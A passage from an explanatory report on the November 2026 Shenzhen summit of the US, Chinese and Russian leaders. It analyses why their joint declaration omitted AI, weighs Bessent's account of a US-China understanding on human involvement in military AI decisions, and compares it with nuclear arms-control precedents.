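A third comparison is launch notices, which Russia gave voluntarily for years. It stopped in about 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. In 2010 the United States agreed to announce most of its launches, and diplomats expected Russia to resume, according to The Moscow Times. The arrangement could recover because everyone could see who was keeping to it. If one government quietly stopped requiring officers to assess its warnings, the others could not see the change and would not know to complain.

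A promise about AI that cannot be verified is worth making if it is specific enough for a government's own staff to follow, but it is a poor basis for trusting a rival in a crisis.

### A checklist for any future text

Five features make a promise easier to carry out and harder to forget. The table shows how the Lima statement and the 1988 agreement on launch notices compare on each one.

| Feature | What to look for | Lima, 2024 | Launch notices, 1988 |
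|---|---|---|---|
| Named systems | Could an engineer tell whether a program is covered? | No | Yes, two classes of missile |
| A responsible office | Who has to act on Monday morning? | None | The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
| A date | When must something happen? | None | At least 24 hours before each launch |
| A reporting duty | What must each side tell the others? | Nothing | Its planned launches |
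| A way to raise doubts | Where can a government take a complaint? | Nowhere | Consultations between the two governments |

A text on AI could include all five without requiring inspections of nuclear sites. If negotiators could agree on only one, a date for the first meeting would be a good choice, because anyone can see whether the meeting took place and officials could use it to work on the other four.

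## What the leaders agreed on 19 November and what followed

In Shenzhen the three presidents promised to hold a dialogue on nuclear risk, but set no date and left AI out of their joint text. Trump and Xi made the only new promise about AI and weapons that week, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day.

### Ninety minutes at Kylin Villa

The leaders met at Kylin Villa. They spoke for 90 minutes according to The Star's *Once unthinkable, Trump-Xi-Putin summit makes Russia and Beijing the biggest winners* (2026), or 80 minutes according to AFP's *Trump says summit with Xi, Putin 'making history'* (2026), published in The New Indian Express.

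In comments that Xinhua released before the talks, Xi called the three countries "the main victors of World War II," and Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov had recalled their wartime alliance on 16 November, as the Arms Control Association reports. The comparison with the wartime alliance is a little loose, because Franklin Roosevelt met China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, in Cairo in 1943 and then Joseph Stalin in Tehran, but the three never sat down together. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Trump, Xi and Putin's historic summit* (2026) describes Shenzhen as the first time leaders of these countries had all met. The comparison was most useful to Putin, because it put Russia on a level with China, whose economy is about ten times as large.

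In the televised opening, Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, but that giving them up was not easy. Xi said that the world is at peace when major powers live in harmony. Putin spoke of shared interests in settling regional conflicts, including the one in Ukraine, where the crippling of a key bridge to Crimea had just set back his forces.

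The rest of the meeting took place behind closed doors. The Arms Control Association used the Chinese readout and Putin's news conference to list what the leaders discussed besides nuclear weapons: Ukraine, the Middle East, the Korean peninsula, freedom of navigation, the law of the sea and the International Criminal Court. The South China Morning Post's sources had described Ukraine and Korea as mostly off the agenda. UN reform and fuel supplies, which are in the declaration, and AI, which Putin mentioned, bring the total to ten subjects, including nuclear weapons. The leaders had an average of nine minutes for each, including time for interpretation.

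In his written comments, Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" that the world should eventually destroy, which is China's usual position. Somewhat surprisingly, he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The omission could be a courtesy from a host who did not want to start with a quarrel, or a sign that China was becoming more flexible. The request for an American cut of 2,000 weapons, which Trump reported that morning, suggests it was a courtesy. Trump also told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons but that deep reductions were "a hard thing to do for me."

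### The four points

The declaration is short. In the English text that Xinhua published, a preamble thanks China for hosting and commits the three leaders to "maintaining strategic stability and international security." Four numbered points follow.

The first commits the three countries, as permanent members of the Security Council, to reforming the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges, but does not specify any reforms. In the second, they plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products, without giving an amount.

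In the third point, the leaders agreed that the consent of states and the immunity of their officials are of "paramount importance," and that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. This was valuable for Putin because the court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2023 over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, which Moscow denies. It was also easy to agree on because none of the three countries is a member of the court.

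In the last point, on nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. "Will conduct" is firmer than the "plan to" in the point on fuel, but the leaders did not say when the dialogue would start, who would lead it or how often officials would meet. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had hoped for a commitment and clear directives, and the text contains only the commitment.

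The point sets no limits on warheads, missiles, missile defenses or nuclear tests, and does not commit anyone to negotiate such limits. Half of the promised dialogue may not concern the three countries' arsenals, because "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" means stopping other countries from getting them. Officials could spend a meeting on Iran or North Korea and still keep the promise. That may have made the wording easier for China to accept, though no official has said so.

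The word "AI" does not appear anywhere in the text, and neither does any phrase about human control, command systems or early warning.

### Whose name comes first

Each government published its own version of the declaration. The title of China's version lists China, Russia and the United States, in that order, and the text names Xi first. *Россия, США и Китай приняли декларацию* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reproduces the Kremlin's version, whose title lists Russia first, then China and the United States. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) names Trump first and calls Xi "State Chairman," a literal translation of his Chinese title, which Beijing translates as "President."

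Governments that issue a joint text usually each name themselves first in their own copy, so that none has to accept second place.

RT's *Опубликована совместная декларация лидеров России, США и КНР* (2026) quotes most of the Russian text. The quoted part makes the same points in the same order as the Chinese text and promises a dialogue just as firmly. The only notable difference is in the sentence on nuclear war, which says such a war must never be "unleashed" in the Russian text and never be "fought" in the English. Moscow used the same verb in the 1980s, so the exception it could allow is not new. Read strictly, the Russian wording forbids only starting a nuclear war, while the English would also forbid retaliating.

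In Shenzhen the governments at least agreed on a text. Eight days earlier, Rubio and Wang Yi had given accounts of the same phone call that hardly overlapped.

### A sentence from 1985

Ronald Reagan used the sentence about nuclear war in speeches before he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it in Geneva in November 1985. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty repeated it on 3 January 2022 in their *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (The White House, 2022).

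Very different events followed the two earlier statements. In Geneva in 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev also told their experts to study centers for reducing nuclear risk. These became the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which still handle notices of missile launches. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles. In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after the five-power statement, and within a week of the invasion Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher level of alert. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to what governments will do next. The results after Geneva came from the work that officials were given along with it.

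The 2022 statement was also longer than the nuclear point in the Shenzhen declaration. The five governments called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities." They said that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, and that each government intended to strengthen its own measures against unauthorized or unintended use. A clause on AI would have fit naturally with those measures, since software that misreads a sensor could cause an unintended launch. In Shenzhen the leaders kept the famous sentence, left out the passage on unintended use and added the promise of a dialogue.

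### What the leaders said about AI

Putin said that the three leaders had discussed the threats from AI, and he returned to the subject on 26 November. His remark is the best evidence that AI came up in the three-way meeting. It does not show that the leaders discussed nuclear command, because "threats from AI" could equally mean cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. The Arms Control Association does not include AI in its list of subjects. The list could easily be incomplete, so it does not contradict Putin, but it suggests that AI was not a large part of the conversation.

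Trump was describing a different conversation when he said, according to Reuters, that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a rule about weapons to a filter on a chatbot. The two presidents also met without Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Bessent was more specific on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions," and later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

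| Who was present | Who described it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, Xi and Putin | Putin | The leaders discussed threats from AI |
| Trump, Xi and Putin | All three governments, in the declaration | Nothing on AI |
| Trump and Xi | Trump | They agreed that guardrails for AI were good |
| Trump and Xi | Bessent | They agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

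Bessent's versions of the understanding differ on which military decisions must involve humans. If "any" decision must, a person has to take part each time a warship's software chooses which incoming missile to shoot at first, even with only seconds to act. If the rule covers only "major" operations, the crew can leave the gun on automatic. A nuclear strike is a major operation on any reading, so the understanding presumably covers it.

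The understanding Bessent described is broader than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it requires less of the human. Someone who only presses a button to confirm a decision can be "involved" in it, while "control" suggests at least the power to refuse. The understanding is also less well documented. Both governments reported the Lima statement in their own accounts, whereas AsiaOne's article has only Bessent's description, from an interview that also covered chips and tariffs. Officials who had to apply the understanding would need to know which of the sentences the two presidents had accepted.

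### The American and Chinese track

Trump and Xi had been working on AI without Russia since at least September, when Xi visited the United States. They agreed during the visit to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The military communications could matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel, because a false alarm is a military crisis whether or not AI caused it.

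CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the two leaders also agreed at the September meeting to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." The new term makes it harder to write rules. A promise about superintelligence in the usual sense would not cover a program that classifies infrared flashes as missiles or sunlight, and it might not cover any system that a military uses today. Bessent clearly meant AI in general, but a lawyer reading the promise in five years might not know that.

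By 10 November Bessent was saying that the two countries would advance a new dialogue on AI. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that Xi proposed cooperation on AI on 18 November, as Trump arrived. Stan also described disputes surrounding Trump's visit to Shenzhen, over American limits on chip exports and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. China had already objected to such restrictions at the 2024 talks in Geneva.

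Bessent argued that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He has a point about nuclear weapons, because a government can refuse to sell chips and still agree that a person must approve a missile launch. Competition is harder to separate from limits on military AI in conventional war. If one side thinks its software can pick targets in seconds, it will see waiting for a person's approval as giving up part of its lead.

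The leaders therefore reached only an oral understanding in Shenzhen. The incident channel and the work on crisis communications had been agreed in September, and Bessent did not describe a new text, office or meeting schedule.

### Why the declaration left AI out

None of the three governments has explained the omission, so any answer is partly a guess. Some guesses have more behind them than others.

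The best-supported explanation is that Washington and Beijing preferred to deal with AI between themselves. They had a channel, a planned dialogue and, by Bessent's account, an understanding about military decisions reached during the same visit, all of which are on the record. Russia has much less to offer in a discussion of advanced AI, since the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. But the evidence shows only that the two governments had another place to discuss AI, not that either decided to keep the subject out of the three-way text. They could also have repeated the principle with Russia without harming their own talks.

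There is also evidence of Russian reluctance in the objections Moscow raised when it voted against the UN resolution in 2025. All of them would have applied to a sentence on AI alone. But there is no evidence that anyone proposed such a sentence to the Russians in November and that they rejected it. Russia had also endorsed human involvement in nuclear decisions that spring, and Putin was evidently willing to talk about AI.

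Lack of time can explain why there was no detailed agreement with definitions and reporting duties, since officials had only a few weeks and no settled agenda. It doesn't explain why they didn't agree on even one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. They found time to agree on petroleum products and the immunity of officials, and they already had a sentence on human control from Lima that two of the three governments had accepted.

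Another possibility is that the governments were never close to agreeing on AI, as the cautious wording of the 11 November report suggested. This fits everything that happened afterwards, but it doesn't explain why they failed to agree on a subject that one of the sources had called easy.

Another possibility, for which there is no direct evidence, is that the three governments regard AI as part of "reducing nuclear risks" and intend to take it up in the dialogue. Russia would find this arrangement the most comfortable, because it believes AI belongs with the rest of strategic stability. The phrase is broad enough to include AI, but also broad enough that officials could meet for years without mentioning it.

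My best guess would combine the first two explanations.

### Reactions

Trump told NBC that the summit was "a 12" on a scale of zero to ten and spoke of "fantastic relationships built." Wang Yi called it a "peace summit" and said the leaders had established a "new paradigm" for relations among the powers. Putin claimed less than the other two, saying only that the discussion had been open, which he thought none of them had expected.

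All three praised the meeting more than the text, understandably, since the text contains little that any of them could present as an achievement, and for Putin the meeting itself was the main gain. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that Putin had gained credibility and an escape from "pariah status," while Trump had gained "a photo opportunity he didn't need." The Star's headline also called Russia and Beijing the biggest winners.

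Eyal thought the most interesting part of the declaration was the passage on international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said. On his reading, the leaders did agree on something of substance, and it was bad for everyone else.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the reaffirmation on nuclear weapons "positive" but said, "We need much more than rhetoric. We need action on disarmament diplomacy." *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the group's December editorial, expresses the same doubt in its title.

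Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the summit "a historic embarrassment" and a betrayal by a president who bows to adversaries "for a photo op." He objected to the meeting itself, so a stronger nuclear text might not have changed his mind. His opinion could matter later because any treaty from the dialogue would need the Senate's consent, and Trump's Republicans had just lost control of Congress in the midterm elections.

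European allies met in Berlin on the day of the summit. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, criticized the "Yalta format," a reference to the 1945 conference where the American, British and Soviet leaders settled much of Europe's future without most of the countries concerned. Xi and Ushakov had offered the wartime alliance as a flattering comparison, but for central European governments that history is a reason for alarm. Europeans' immediate worry was Ukraine, which the leaders at the summit discussed with no Ukrainian present and left out of the declaration.

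### Waiting for a date

Wang said after the summit that officials below the leaders would continue to coordinate among the three countries. None of the governments described any other follow-up at the time. The Arms Control Association reported the promise of a dialogue in its December issue but gave no date, place or list of participants.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Most of the unfinished business that Bessent described is about trade, namely the future of a tariff truce and lower duties on about $30 billion of each country's exports to the other. Russia also belongs to the G20, so officials from all three governments could use the summit to arrange a first meeting on nuclear risk.

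When Biden and Putin met in Geneva in June 2021, they reaffirmed the same sentence about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on strategic stability, also without giving a date. Their officials first met six weeks later and met twice more before the invasion of Ukraine ended the talks. At that pace, the dialogue promised in Shenzhen would begin by the end of December.
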